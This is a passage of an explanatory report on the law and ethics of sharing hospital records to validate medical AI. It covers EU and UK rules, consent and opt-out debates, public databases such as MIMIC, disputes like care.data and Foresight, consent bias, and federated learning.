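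These duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 for medical devices, and to 2 December 2027 for a separate list of high-risk uses that includes emergency triage. The delay allows time to finish the technical standards, which are late. Products already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the new requirements unless their design changes significantly. Products intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

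The rules for medical devices may change again before then. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes a proposal to make device law the main framework for medical AI. Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reported that the European Parliament would vote in December on the revision of device law.

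Article 10 does not require external validation as such. A developer could train and test on different patients from the same hospitals, provided those hospitals represent the intended market. But a company that wants to sell across the EU will find it hard to argue that one hospital in Bavaria represents patients in Portugal and Finland. It needs records from other hospitals, which the AI Act gives it no right to obtain. The developer is responsible if its data are too narrow. A hospital that shares too much risks a fine under the GDPR, while one that refuses to share breaks neither law. The European Health Data Space, due to open hospital records to permit holders from 2029, is partly meant to fix this.

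Article 4a, added by the 2026 amendments, lets developers use health data, ethnicity and other sensitive information to detect and correct bias if anonymous or synthetic data would not suffice. They must protect the data, give no other party access, and delete the data after correcting the bias. A company can therefore use the records it already has to check whether its model misses more cases among Black patients. If those records include too few Black patients, Article 4a does not oblige any hospital to supply more.

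### Confidentiality and approvals in Britain

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since amended its own version. British hospitals still need a lawful basis and an exception for health data, but Parliament has created an exception for the whole country that covers research in the public interest. British courts may take *EDPS v SRB* into account but do not have to follow it.

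Hospitals must also respect the common law duty of confidentiality, which is separate from data protection law. The General Medical Council's *Confidentiality*, guidance from the doctors' regulator, explains that information doctors acquire in their professional capacity is generally confidential. A hospital cannot normally disclose it without the patient's consent, even if the disclosure would satisfy the UK GDPR. In England and Wales, the main legal route to disclosure without consent is section 251 of the NHS Act 2006, which allows the duty to be lifted temporarily for medical research and other important work. Scotland and Northern Ireland have their own arrangements.

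*What is confidential patient information and why is it used?*, from the Health Research Authority (HRA), explains that Section 251 is meant for cases where researchers cannot use anonymised information and cannot practically ask for consent. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG), an independent panel, considers whether the public interest justifies the disclosure. For research, the HRA then decides. Support often comes with conditions. In one case in the HRA's *March 2025 Sub Committee CAG minutes* (2025), the group wanted to approve the plan for informing patients before any records moved, and wanted confirmation that the organisations involved met NHS security standards.

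A hospital can refuse to share records even when a study has section 251 support. NHS England's *Do I need to apply to the Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG)?* states that this support does not itself give applicants access to data. Research in the NHS in England and Wales also needs HRA Approval, which combines a check of the study's legal and governance arrangements with an ethics committee's opinion where the study needs one. Each hospital then confirms that it has the staff and resources to take part.

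The national data opt-out lets patients in England refuse the use of their confidential information for purposes beyond their own care. According to NHS Digital's *Section 251 and the application of national data opt-outs*, the opt-out applies when a hospital discloses records under section 251, so the hospital must first remove the records of patients who have opted out. It does not apply to data from which the recipient cannot identify anyone. A researcher who does not need identifiable records therefore avoids review by the advisory group and keeps a more complete set of patients.

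The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 made research somewhat easier under the UK GDPR. It put into the law itself that scientific research can be commercial and that patients can consent to a broad area of research. It also lets a hospital skip notifying each patient about a new research use if that would take disproportionate effort, the exception that EU hospitals lack. Most of these changes took effect in February 2026. The Act also lets the government set binding information standards for suppliers of NHS computer systems, which could eventually make records from different hospitals easier to combine. It left the duty of confidentiality and section 251 in place.

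### A German model in France and England

Suppose a German university hospital has used its own records to train a model that predicts which pneumonia patients will need intensive care. A company founded by the hospital's researchers wants to sell the model, and asks a hospital in Lyon and another in Leeds for the records of 10,000 pneumonia patients each.

The German hospital could train the model under the Health Data Use Act because it was studying its own records. Before it gives the model to the company, it must check whether the model contains personal data. The model uses thirty measurements and no text. The hospital tries to recover individual patients' data from it, fails, and documents the attempt. If it had succeeded, handing over the model would have disclosed patient data to an outsider, which the Act generally does not permit.

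In France, the Lyon hospital relies on its public task and the company on legitimate interests. Both use the research exception as French law applies it. If the study fits the CNIL's standard procedure for studies of existing records, the company declares that it will comply and can begin without individual authorisation. The hospital informs the patients, leaves out those who object, codes the remaining records and sends them to Germany. If the study departs from the procedure, perhaps because the hospital cannot reach most of the patients, a national committee reviews the project and the CNIL must authorise it.

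In Leeds, the company needs HRA Approval and the hospital's agreement. It is easiest if staff who already have access to the records as part of patients' care extract the thirty measurements and the outcome, replace dates with hours since admission, and remove everything that might identify someone. The company then receives no confidential patient information, so it doesn't need section 251 support and the opt-out doesn't apply. The UK allows transfers to EU countries, so sending the file to Germany adds little work even if a lawyer decides to treat it as personal data.

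The English process is longer if the company also wants to know which patients died after leaving hospital. Someone must then match the hospital's records with the national register of deaths, normally by NHS number. If that means disclosing identifiable records outside the care team without consent, the company will probably need section 251 support, and the hospital will have to remove the records of patients who have opted out.

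Even if the company meets every requirement in France, the Lyon hospital may tell it that no analyst is available. The company could then limit its product to German hospitals, where its existing data come from, or negotiate with another French hospital.

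## The case for making records easier to share

People who want to make sharing easier argue that when a hospital turns down a developer's request, it harms other patients, because doctors get worse models or models that nobody has properly tested. Seastedt, Schwab and colleagues (2022), in *Global healthcare fairness*, argue that slowing medical AI would harm patients too much to justify holding back large public databases over imperfect anonymisation. They accept that the risk of someone tracing a record to its patient will never be zero. They want society to agree on an acceptable level of risk, let hospitals share data when the risk is below that level, and heavily punish anyone who tries to identify patients.

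Obermeyer (2025), in *Lowering the Cost of Healthcare*, made a similar case to Congress, writing that "delays in data access mean lives lost." He is a physician at Berkeley who helped train a model that predicts sudden cardiac death from an electrocardiogram, a tracing of the heart's electrical activity. Sudden cardiac death kills more than 300,000 Americans each year, yet two-thirds of the defibrillators that doctors implant to prevent it never fire. Obermeyer needed ten years to assemble the data and eventually did the work with colleagues in Sweden, where it was quicker.

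Sweden applies the GDPR, so strict privacy law cannot fully explain the American delay. Obermeyer also blames record-system vendors, which often restrict or charge for access to scans and heart tracings, and federal agencies that take months or years to release data. His main request on privacy law is a narrow one, that HHS identify fast, reliable ways to remove identifiers from notes and images and confirm that these methods meet the 18-identifier standard, so that hospitals would not need an expert for each dataset. Obermeyer has a commercial interest in the subject because he co-founded Dandelion Health, a company that assembles health data for AI.

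### Four factual claims and a moral one

The argument concludes that the present rules cost more than they save. It needs all five of these premises.

| Premise | Kind | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Untested models harm patients | Factual | Models that stay accurate at new hospitals |
| Testing needs records from many hospitals | Factual | Local tests that catch the same failures, or tests that leave records where they are |
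| Present rules make those records slow or impossible to get | Factual | Delays that come mainly from contracts, staffing and incompatible software |
| Responsibly shared records have done little documented harm | Factual | Harm that nobody detects or reports |
| Hospitals may expose patients to a small risk without asking them if others benefit greatly | Moral | A right to control one's own record, however small the risk |

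Seastedt and colleagues searched five years of American news and found no case of anyone identifying a patient from a health database. But the rules may be one reason the harm has been small, since hospitals removed identifiers before releasing the data and many made users sign agreements. This record therefore supports sharing more data on the same terms, which is mostly what Seastedt and colleagues want, much more than it supports relaxing the terms. They also call patients' stewardship of their own data a fundamental right, so they are less opposed to patient control than their title suggests.

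Changing the rules might not be enough, because a hospital that shares records takes on a risk and often gets nothing in return. Watson, Gallifant and colleagues (2023), in *Delivering on NIH data sharing requirements*, argue that hospitals use the fines for privacy breaches as a reason not to share. They coined the term "Open Data in Appearance Only" for when researchers intend to share data but never transfer any. Since 2023 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, has required a data-sharing plan with each new grant. Watson and colleagues want funders to add more conditions to grants, and they want committees to encourage researchers to comply.

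### The duty of easy rescue

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016), in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society*, begin their moral argument for using health data with a thought experiment by the philosopher Peter Singer. Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a child drowning. Wading in will muddy the walker's clothes, but walking on would be monstrous. The general principle is that people ought to help others when the benefit is large and the burden on themselves is small.

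A single record won't save anyone, so Porsdam Mann and colleagues add a collective version of the argument, which says that if many people can together produce a large benefit, and the burden on each is small, each ought to contribute. Suppose a blood shortage would end if everyone posted a few millilitres of blood. Each person ought to do so, even though no single donation would make a noticeable difference. Records are easier to give than blood, because the hospital already has them and the patient doesn't have to do anything. The burden on the patient is the added risk that the record leaks and someone uses it to do harm.

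To gauge this risk, Porsdam Mann and colleagues used the federal list of large health data breaches. Breaches at American health care providers exposed about 69,000 records a year, or roughly one for every 5,000 people. By comparison, about one American in 150 is injured in traffic each year. They call their estimate very rough, and research would account for only part of the risk.

The figure excludes breaches at hospitals' contractors because the firms responsible for most of them did not do research. That exclusion is harder to justify for medical AI, since a developer can test a model while working as a hospital's contractor. Including every breach on the list raises the figure to about one record for every 300 people a year, which is still about half the rate of traffic injuries. Most of those leaks would have happened without any research, because hospitals and their contractors hold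 the records anyway. However, comparing the rates reveals little about severity, since a leaked psychiatric history could lead to someone losing a job, while a leaked cholesterol result probably would not.

The duty does not cover studies with more than minimal risk, which may include studies of rare diseases, of sensitive subjects such as mental health, or of records with names and addresses. For these studies, researchers should ask for consent if they can, and go ahead without it only if the public benefit very significantly outweighs the likely harm. For minimal-risk studies, Porsdam Mann and colleagues want ethics boards to grant access without consent by default. They also want a national authority to decide the harder cases. They argue that anyone harmed by a breach should receive public compensation without having to prove fault, because everyone shares the benefits of research but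 a few unlucky people bear the harm.

Even if patients have a duty to share their records, that does not automatically entitle a hospital to share them on their behalf. People ought to keep many promises, for example, that no official may force them to keep. Porsdam Mann and colleagues answer that societies already impose small burdens for the common good, such as taxes, jury service and, in some countries, compulsory vaccination. Defenders of consent reject the duty itself. Ploug (2020), for example, denies in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* that easy rescue creates a strict duty to take part in such research.

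Another argument appeals to reciprocity. Doctors treat today's patients partly with knowledge drawn from earlier patients' records, so a patient who accepts treatment but withholds a record benefits from other people's records without contributing one. In *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development*, Müller (2022) rejects a general duty but describes a related argument about money. Taxes and shared insurance contributions pay for most of the care that generates records, so on this view the records are a public good and patients cannot claim exclusive rights to them. This argument is more persuasive in the NHS than in a country where patients pay large bills themselves. It is also more persuasive if the patients who supply the records can later benefit from the model, which they may not if their hospital cannot afford the price a company charges for it.

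### Where the data come from

Supporters of easier sharing also appeal to fairness. If outside records are hard to get, researchers use those of their own hospitals, and the hospitals with the most researchers are in a few rich places. In *Toward Fairness in Health Care Training Data*, Kaushal, Altman and Langlotz (2020) examined 74 studies from 2015 to 2019 that trained diagnostic algorithms on American patients. In 56 of them, at least one group of patients came from an identifiable state. California supplied patients for 22 of the 56, Massachusetts for 15 and New York for 14, while 34 states supplied none. According to Stanford HAI, the university institute that published the analysis, 71% of the 56 used patients from at least one of these three states, and about 60% used no other identifiable states. The remaining 18 studies used only groups that spanned several states, so the three states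 supplied identifiable groups in just over half of all 74.

More recent counts are by country instead of by state. *Gender and racial bias unveiled*, a review of 390 studies of clinical models, found that 32% of the models came from China, Taiwan and Hong Kong, 22% from the European Union and 18% from the United States. In *Characterizing patients who benefit from mature medical AI models*, which covered studies published up to January 2024, Chen, Li and Lin (2026) counted the patients on whom researchers had evaluated models already in clinical use, rather than the patients in the training data. About 95% of the patient groups came from high-income or upper-middle-income countries, and none came from a low-income country. The models were more accurate than clinicians in the country or city where their developers had built them, but not elsewhere.

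These counts show that development is concentrated, but not that privacy rules caused it. HIPAA applies in all 50 states, so it cannot by itself explain why California supplied so many studies and Alabama none. Seastedt and colleagues argue that stricter rules would shut out poorer countries because richer ones can better afford to comply, but they concede that no data directly support this. They also note that electronic records are uncommon in much of sub-Saharan Africa because they are expensive and the power supply is unreliable, problems that no change in privacy law would fix. They therefore want richer countries to help pay for record systems and data collection, and disadvantaged groups to have a say in how others use their data.

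The appeal to reciprocity is weakest for patients who have never benefited from medical AI, yet the fairness argument depends most on sharing their records. Such a patient in rural Uganda owes AI developers very little. Developers who want that patient's record would have to offer something in return, such as a model that works in the local clinic.

### How MIMIC works

MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital's research database, is the best-known example of what supporters want. The physician Leo Anthony Celi helped build it and also co-wrote *Global healthcare fairness* and the paper on NIH data sharing. As Johnson and colleagues explain, the team first excluded children and people on a list of patients who needed extra protection. It replaced patient and admission numbers with random ones, then shifted all of a patient's dates by the same amount. A stay in 2012 might appear to take place in 2150,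 but the time between a blood test and a dose of a drug stays the same. The database gives a three-year range for the real date, such as 2011 to 2013, so researchers can study how care has changed.

The team ran two programs on the notes to find identifying details. If either program flagged a word, the team replaced it with three underscores, and people then checked the results. This removes more harmless text than a single program would, but a name gets through only if both programs and the human reviewers miss it.

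To use the data, a researcher takes a course on research with human subjects, signs an agreement and downloads the database from the PhysioNet website. Everyone signs the same agreement, so nobody has to negotiate a contract, which was typically the slowest step at the University of Iowa. Seastedt and colleagues note that users must also share the code they write. Users may not pass the data on, and PhysioNet's *Use of MIMIC Data with Large Language Models and Online Services* (2025) confirms that this rules out sending the data to an outside company's language model through its programming interface.

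Researchers can still use a language model on their own computers. *M3* (Al Attrach, Moreira and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that lets researchers search the MIMIC-IV database in plain English instead of a database language. On a small demonstration version of the database, a model running on a laptop answered 93 of 100 questions correctly, compared with 94 for a commercial model. The full database now covers about 365,000 people and 94,000 intensive care stays.

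Researchers have published thousands of papers using MIMIC, and hospitals in other countries have built similar databases. Open access also lets outsiders check results. *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* comes with code that anyone with access to MIMIC-IV can use to rebuild the study's dataset. *Benchmarking imputation methods on real-world clinical time series* compares ways to fill gaps in records, using German hospital data, a Swiss database and an earlier version of MIMIC. Other researchers can get the MIMIC and Swiss data through PhysioNet, but the team withholds the raw German data because of privacy law and offers only coded data on request.

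Researchers in some countries are losing access to shared data. PhysioNet's *Access Restrictions Under DOJ Data Security Program* (2025) announced limits on certain datasets for users in the six countries listed in the Justice Department's rule on bulk data. Under NIH's *Implementation Update*, institutions in those countries have also been unable to use the agency's controlled-access data since April 2025. Scientists in Cuba or Venezuela may therefore be unable to get data that scientists in the United States can download for free.

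### One hospital in Boston

One objection is that researchers rely too heavily on MIMIC. Most studies that externally tested intensive-care models used it, which means that much of the field has been learning from the drug choices and billing habits of one American teaching hospital. Free access may make this worse, because a researcher who can download records from Boston has less reason to spend a year negotiating for records from Nairobi.

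Supporters can reply that the remedy is to open more databases, and several already exist. Johnson and colleagues list one with about 200,000 stays at 208 American hospitals, others from Amsterdam and Bern, and one with about 14,000 stays at a children's hospital in Zhejiang, China. A developer can train a model on the Boston records and test it on the others without negotiating with each hospital. Open data are useful outside intensive care too. *A scoping review of artificial intelligence as a medical device* found that 45% of the datasets used to validate commercial eye-image models were publicly available. Free databases also cannot explain most of the concentration elsewhere in medicine, since *Gender and racial bias unveiled* found that developers had built only 16% of models from accessible open data.

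But opening more databases widens the range of patients only if hospitals in many places take part, and so far most participating hospitals have been in rich countries. According to *State of abdominal CT datasets*, about 75% of public collections of abdominal CT scans come from the United States, Canada and Europe. *From Data Poverty to Data Sovereignty* cites a review of 110 collections of MRI scans that found none from a low- or middle-income country.

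Open databases are also weak test material because thousands of developers have downloaded them. Obermeyer insists that a fair test use data new to the model, and nobody can guarantee that for these records. Even a developer who never trains on them may test repeatedly, adjust the model after each disappointing score, and end up with one that suits those particular patients. Someone therefore has to withhold some records from developers. Dandelion Health is working with the American Heart Association on a service that evaluates heart models using the company's own data.

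## The case for keeping patients' control over their records

Patients tell doctors things they would hide from an employer or even a spouse, because they want to get better. In *Data sovereignty and stewardship* (Ali, 2026), a London doctor training as a general practitioner writes that patients "trust us with their most intimate stories." People who want patients to keep control think this trust limits what anyone may do with the record. A woman who tells her doctor about a miscarriage has agreed to the use of that information in her care, but not to helping a company test a product, however useful the product is and however carefully the hospital removes her name.

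They also object that patients carry the risk. The developer can sell the model if a test goes well, but patients suffer if their records leak, and no court can make other people forget a diagnosis. After breaches at UK Biobank, a research database of British volunteers, the campaign group medConfidential argued in *Why the Biobank breaches matter to you* that acquaintances are a greater worry than strangers, because every patient has met people who know something about their health and might recognise the record.

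The last part of the argument is that losing patients' trust also harms developers. People who stop trusting the health service may tell doctors less or withdraw their records from research, and either makes the data worse. Ploug cites studies in which 12 to 15% of patients had withheld information from health care staff because of privacy worries. Those worries were about health records in general, though, so the figure does not measure how many patients would speak more freely if researchers asked for consent.

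### Disputes over patients' records

In 2013 NHS England announced care.data, a plan to copy coded GP records into a national database and link them to hospital records. It sent a leaflet to households in early 2014, but many people said they never saw one, and critics complained that it did not explain clearly how to refuse. NHS England paused the programme within weeks and closed it in 2016. The government tried again in 2021 with a similar scheme for GP records, and campaigners urged people to opt out. *NHS national data opt-outs* (Tazare, Henderson and colleagues, 2024) reports 1.34 million new opt-outs in one month. The share of GP patients in England who had opted out rose from 2.77% to 4.97%. It was still 5.40% in January 2024, so few people seem to have opted back in after the controversy subsided. A badly explained scheme can therefore deprive researchers of records for years, although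 about 95% of patients had not opted out.

The Royal Free, a London hospital trust, agreed in 2015 to give identifiable records of about 1.6 million patients to DeepMind, Google's AI company. DeepMind used them to test Streams, an app that used a fixed NHS formula, not AI, to warn staff of sudden kidney damage. The trust thought it could rely on patients' implied consent because the app was for their care. In 2017 the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, found that the trust had broken the law. The ICO found that patients would not have expected this use, that the trust had not informed them properly, and that it had not shown that the test needed so many records. The trust promised to change its practices but paid no fine, and the courts later dismissed a claim against Google on the patients' behalf. This dispute comes closest to external validation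 because DeepMind was testing a product before hospitals used it. A hospital cannot treat such a test as care just because the product may later help patients.

Under a 2017 research partnership, the University of Chicago gave Google "de-identified" records of every adult treated at its hospital from January 2010 through June 2016, according to the district court's opinion in *Dinerstein v. Google and University of Chicago*. Matt Dinerstein, an inpatient in June 2015, sued, arguing that the records still contained enough detail for Google to work out who he was. The district court dismissed the case in 2020. In 2023 an appeal court upheld the dismissal on the different ground that he had not plausibly claimed any concrete injury, according to Midpage's *Matt Dinerstein v. Google LLC*. The appeal court therefore never decided whether the university had broken its promises to him. Supporters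 of sharing can point out that nobody showed any harm, but supporters of patient control can reply that a patient who objects to the sharing itself must be able to refuse beforehand, because a federal court may not hear the complaint afterwards.

Foresight, like Comet, predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Two London universities trained it on records of about 57 million people in England, containing more than 10 billion events, according to NHS England's *Foresight AI case study*. The researchers worked in a secure processing environment that neither the records nor the model could leave, and the companies that supplied the computing power could not see either. But the records included GP data that NHS England had collected for Covid-19 research. A joint committee of the British Medical Association and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) said that nobody had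 told it about the new use, Digital Health reported in *AI project to predict health outcomes paused over GP data concern*. The committee asked for a pause and for NHS England to refer itself to the ICO (RCGP, 2025). NHS England paused the project, which was still listed as paused on its project page in July 2025.

NHS England and the campaign group medConfidential disagree about how Foresight got approval. NHS England describes a rigorous process in which members of the public took part. medConfidential's complaint to the ICO, *Did HDRUK and NHS England satisfy their Data Protection Act obligations* (2025), alleges that the doctors who normally advise on GP data never reviewed the project. It also alleges that a research institute approved Foresight through a process set up for pandemic studies, and that when NHS England sent the institute's other pending projects to its usual advisory group,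 the group declined to support most of them. These allegations are not regulatory findings. When someone asked to see the ICO's correspondence with NHS England about the model, the ICO (2025) withheld part of it.

Nobody has reported a leak from Foresight. The doctors objected to the purpose, so better security would not have satisfied them.

A current dispute concerns Palantir, the American company with a £330 million contract for an NHS data platform. Three of its engineers have administrator access to a national data system, according to NHS England's *Response to the National Data Guardian's request*, though NHS England describes this access as tightly controlled. A health minister told MPs that mistrust of the company was driving opt-outs, which rose by roughly 60,000 in four months, according to Stanciuc's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt out*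 (2026). That is about one GP patient in a thousand, far fewer than in June 2021, and the minister's explanation is not survey evidence from those who opted out. Another 44,000 people filed formal objections to the platform, according to Stanciuc's *Palantir NHS data platform* (2026). In November the government confirmed that Palantir would stay until 2029, which Doctors' Association UK's *Palantir* (2026) called a "missed opportunity" to start phasing the company out of the NHS.

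### Ploug's defence of consent

Porsdam Mann and colleagues argued that sharing a record is a form of easy rescue, that it does patients little harm, and that asking for consent distorts research. Ploug, a Danish philosopher, disputed each claim.

He first distinguishes preventing harm from providing benefits. Anyone who sees a child drowning in a pond must wade in, but nobody has to buy an inflatable toy for a child who is happily bathing there. Research on records often confirms what doctors already know or finds nothing, and even a useful result may take years to reach patients. Giving blood or paying for famine relief prevents suffering more reliably.

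This is a good reply to anyone who thinks people must do whatever prevents the most harm. It is less convincing against a modest duty to help when helping is easy, because a person who gives blood can also share a record. It also applies less well to external validation than to research in general. If a test shows that a sepsis model misses half the cases at a second hospital, that hospital can immediately decide not to use it.

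Ploug also considers whether the state could require patients to share their records as it requires them to pay taxes. Unlike money, a record reveals something about the person who provides it. It also contributes directly to a particular study, whereas taxpayers have little influence over how the state spends their money, so the patient bears more responsibility for the outcome and should choose the purpose. But the state also requires jury service, which is personal too, and one record among 10,000 has hardly more influence on a model's AUC than one person's taxes have on a hospital's budget.

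Ploug objects that Porsdam Mann and colleagues count only breaches as harms. He cites a study that found people with a body mass index between 30 and 40 cost society about €1,400 a year more than the average person. Such a finding may add to prejudice against obese people, or to calls for refusing them treatment, even if every record stays secure. Research can also lead to medicines that only rich patients can afford.

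These harms are real, but individual consent gives little protection against them. An obese patient who refuses to take part still belongs to the group the study describes. Ploug thinks patients who foresee the harm can press researchers to redesign a study or persuade others to refuse, but an ethics board could demand the same changes with much less effort. His argument about values is more persuasive, because even a board that can estimate the risk of a leak cannot know whether a particular patient minds helping a company whose product poorer hospitals will never be able to buy.

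Ploug accepts that asking for consent sometimes distorts results. He argues that this does not justify compulsory participation, because differences between people who agree and people who refuse do not always make results wrong, and wrong results do not always reach patients. He also says that statisticians can correct some of the distortion. The legal scholar Mark Rothstein and the statistician Abigail Shoben made a similar claim, which others dispute, according to *Waiving the consent requirement to mitigate bias in observational precision medicine research*. Correction requires information about the people who refused, which a consent rule usually keeps from researchers. Tazare and colleagues had only totals by age, sex and area for people who had opted out, and could not estimate the effect on any particular study.

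### Who agrees and who refuses

The way researchers ask for consent greatly affects how many people take part. De Man, Wieland-Jorna and colleagues (2023), in *Opt-In and Opt-Out Consent Procedures*, reviewed 15 studies of real decisions about the reuse of health records. In the only randomised comparison, Australian researchers who wanted to link children's vaccination and hospital records asked 564 mothers to opt in and told 565 others that the records would be linked unless they objected. Only 21% of the opt-in group agreed, while 95.6% of the opt-out group stayed in. Since only 4.4% of the opt-out group objected, most of the mothers who ignored the opt-in letter probably had no strong objection.

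Across the opt-in studies, agreement ranged from 18.6% to 99%. It averaged about 86% when someone asked in person or by telephone, and 57% when researchers asked by post.

The largest recent example comes from Radboudumc, a Dutch university hospital that began asking new patients for active consent in 2020. Lutomski and Manders (2024), in *From opt-out to opt-in consent for secondary use of medical data*, followed 101,437 of these patients. About 65% agreed, 8% refused and 27% gave no answer. Early on, staff telephoned patients who had not answered. Of the 363 who then gave a decision, 316 (87%) agreed. Many had missed the question or thought they had already said yes, and without the calls an opt-in rule would have excluded all 316.

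The patients whom an opt-in rule leaves out often differ from the others, but not always in the same direction.

| Patients | How those who agreed differed from the rest |
|---|---|
| Women with invasive breast cancer, New Zealand | Healthier: 3% had cancer that had spread, against 13% of the rest |
| Adults with anaemia, United Kingdom | Younger and less deprived |
| People taking an epilepsy drug, Netherlands | Healthier: fewer other illnesses and less use of antidepressants |
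| New patients at Radboudumc | Fewer aged 80 or over (54% agreed, against 72% of those in their sixties) and fewer born in Turkey (48%, against 74% of those born in the Netherlands) |
| Patients of one German GP practice | Sicker: 76% had a chronic condition, against 52% of the rest |

The first three rows come from the review by de Man and colleagues. In New Zealand, "the rest" includes women whom nobody had asked, so part of that gap may reflect doctors' reluctance to hand a form to someone who is very ill. The German figures come from *Health disparities and selection bias in obtaining broad consent* (Brütting, Moser and colleagues, 2025), which compared 439 patients who had consented with 4,595 others. Sick patients may care more about research, but they also visit more often, which gives staff more chances to ask for consent.

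Other studies found smaller differences or none. *Information Mode–Dependent Success Rates of Obtaining German Medical Informatics Initiative–Compliant Broad Consent* found no significant difference in age, sex or urgency between 68 emergency patients who agreed and 24 who did not, though the groups were too small to rule out a large one. In the Australian trial, the mothers who opted in were older, better educated and richer than those who did not. Under the opt-out rule, the only significant difference was that parents of boys were slightly less likely to stay in.

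Many patients in an emergency department cannot give consent. *Broad consent in the emergency department* reports that staff at four German university hospitals approached 1,138 patients and judged only 48.6% capable of consenting. The most common reason for judging a patient incapable was a language barrier. A model that detects sepsis or stroke has to work on patients who cannot consent.

### When missing patients would mislead a test

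Consent bias distorts an external validation if the missing patients differ in ways that affect the outcome and that the model's inputs do not capture. Among all the New Zealand women with invasive cancer, the disease had spread in about 4%, compared with 3% of those who agreed. Suppose a model estimates each woman's chance that her cancer has spread, and its predictions correctly average 4% for the whole group. If its inputs account for why the women who agreed were healthier, its average prediction for them also falls to 3%, and a test on their records gives the right answer. If they do not, the average stays at 4%, and an accurate model appears to overstate the risk by a third.

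The size of the error also depends on how many patients are missing. Suppose 10% of a hospital's patients develop a complication, and the complication is twice as common among missing patients as among the others. If 5% are missing, roughly the English opt-out rate, the complication rate in the records would be 9.5%. If 35% are missing, as at Radboudumc, it would be 7.4%. Recalibrating a model to fit the second figure would make it less accurate for the hospital's actual patients. In the German practice, the error would be in the opposite direction because the people who agreed were sicker than the rest.

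The AUC can also change. If the oldest and frailest patients drop out, those who remain have more similar risks and are harder to rank, so the AUC may fall even though nothing is wrong with the model. If one hospital uses opt-in consent and another uses an opt-out, a developer may blame the second hospital's equipment or record-keeping for a gap in performance caused by the different consent procedures.

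Checks on small groups are weakened most. For a complication that affects 15% of patients, the 768 Radboudumc patients born in Turkey would include about 115 cases, just above the lower end of the 100-to-200 rule of thumb. The 367 who agreed would include about 55. A developer could therefore report good results for the hospital as a whole without knowing whether the model works for Turkish-born patients.

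Including only patients who consent has changed the conclusion of at least one study of treatment. *The impact of consent on observational research* repeated a British analysis of breast cancer care using only the patients who had consented, and got different results. The original results, based on almost complete records, had been largely reassuring about whether women had equal access to the main treatments.

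English opt-outs are less worrying because they remove so few people from the data, but the rate varies by area and age. Tazare and colleagues found that in June 2021 it was 2.3% in Doncaster and 11.4% in Oldham. It was 6.4% among people in their thirties and 2.8% among those aged 90 or over. The study found no clear link with deprivation. An extra check might be worthwhile for a model tested in Oldham but probably not for one tested in Doncaster.

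### What patients accept

Patients seem more reluctant to share their records in surveys about privacy in general than when a hospital asks them directly. Ploug cites an Australian survey in which 66% of people had privacy concerns about sharing health information for research. Radboudumc told patients that it sometimes wanted to use their information and leftover samples for research into better treatment, and asked whether they consented to "the use of your medical data and residual biomaterial for research." Of those who answered, 89% agreed. The question did not mention outside universities or companies, so a developer cannot treat the 89% as support for sending it the records.

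A signature may also be poor evidence of what a patient has considered. In *High Patient Willingness to Grant Broad Consent for Real-World Data Use*, a 2026 study at a German rheumatology clinic, 292 of 390 patients signed a broad consent form. None of those who declined had looked at the document at the clinic. They were short of time, had no interest in research, or took the form home and never returned it. Almost nobody who signed asked about the content.

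People who know the subject well attach more conditions to broad consent. *Critical consideration towards broad consent by patient experts*, a 2025 interview study of patient organisations that run their own data registries, found that members and representatives often both supported and criticised broad consent in the same conversation. Many tied their approval to explicit preconditions. The sample was small and unusually well informed, so the study is more useful for designing consent forms than for predicting how many people will sign them.

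### Consent, opt-outs and public oversight

| Model | What the patient decides | Share of patients whose records researchers could use |
|---|---|---|
| Consent for each study | Whether to join each study | 79% across ten studies |
| Broad consent | Once, whether to allow research in general or in a broad area | 90% across four studies |
| Opt-out | Whether to object | 96% and 97% in two studies |
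| Public oversight alone | Nothing | All, if the overseers approve |

The percentages come from de Man and colleagues. They don't allow a fair comparison of the models, because the studies differed in who was asked and how.

Consent for each study gives patients the most control, but a hospital that tests five models would have to ask everyone five times. Broad consent avoids this, but patients must agree before anyone knows which companies will want the records. An opt-out keeps the data nearly complete, but it is a real choice only if people know about it. Radboudumc had nearly complete data under its former opt-out largely because patients did not know they could refuse. An internal check at the time found that about nine in ten did not know that researchers might use their records.

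Public oversight can replace individual choice, as when an ethics board waives consent and offers no opt-out. A committee can read a protocol more carefully than a patient in a waiting room can, and the data have no gaps left by patients who opted out. But members of the public helped to approve Foresight, and GPs still objected when they found out. Besides including a few lay members, overseers may need the agreement of the doctors who collected the records.

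Ploug prefers "meta consent", in which patients choose in advance how researchers should ask for their consent. Someone might give broad consent for tests run by the hospital but ask to decide each time a company wants the records. This would suit external validation because patients are most likely to see those two uses differently. But it would also make the consent form longer, and the rheumatology patients who declined had not read the existing form.

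## The case for sending the model to the data

Easier sharing and patient control conflict mainly because a developer normally receives a copy of the records, which it might leak, keep or use for something else. Advocates of sending the model to the data want to avoid making that copy. The hospital would run the model on its own computers, and the developer would still learn how well it works. Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026), in *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, credit this approach with "avoiding complicated data protection issues and data sharing agreements."

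Sending the model to the data does not remove every privacy obstacle. Running a model on a record is a use of that record, and both HIPAA and the GDPR regulate use as well as disclosure. The hospital still needs a legal basis, and often an ethics board's approval. Keeping the records in place also doesn't satisfy people who object to what the records are used for, as GPs did with Foresight. In England, it may weaken patients' control, because the national opt-out doesn't cover data from which the recipient cannot identify anyone.

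### Training one model across several hospitals

In federated learning, a central server sends every hospital the same starting model. Each hospital trains the model on its own patients' records and sends back the adjusted internal numbers, or weights. The server averages the weights and sends out the result, and this repeats until the model stops improving. Only the weights and a few measures of fit leave the hospital, although these can sometimes reveal information about the patients.

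The usual averaging rule gives each hospital influence in proportion to its number of records:

new weight = (n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + …) ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)

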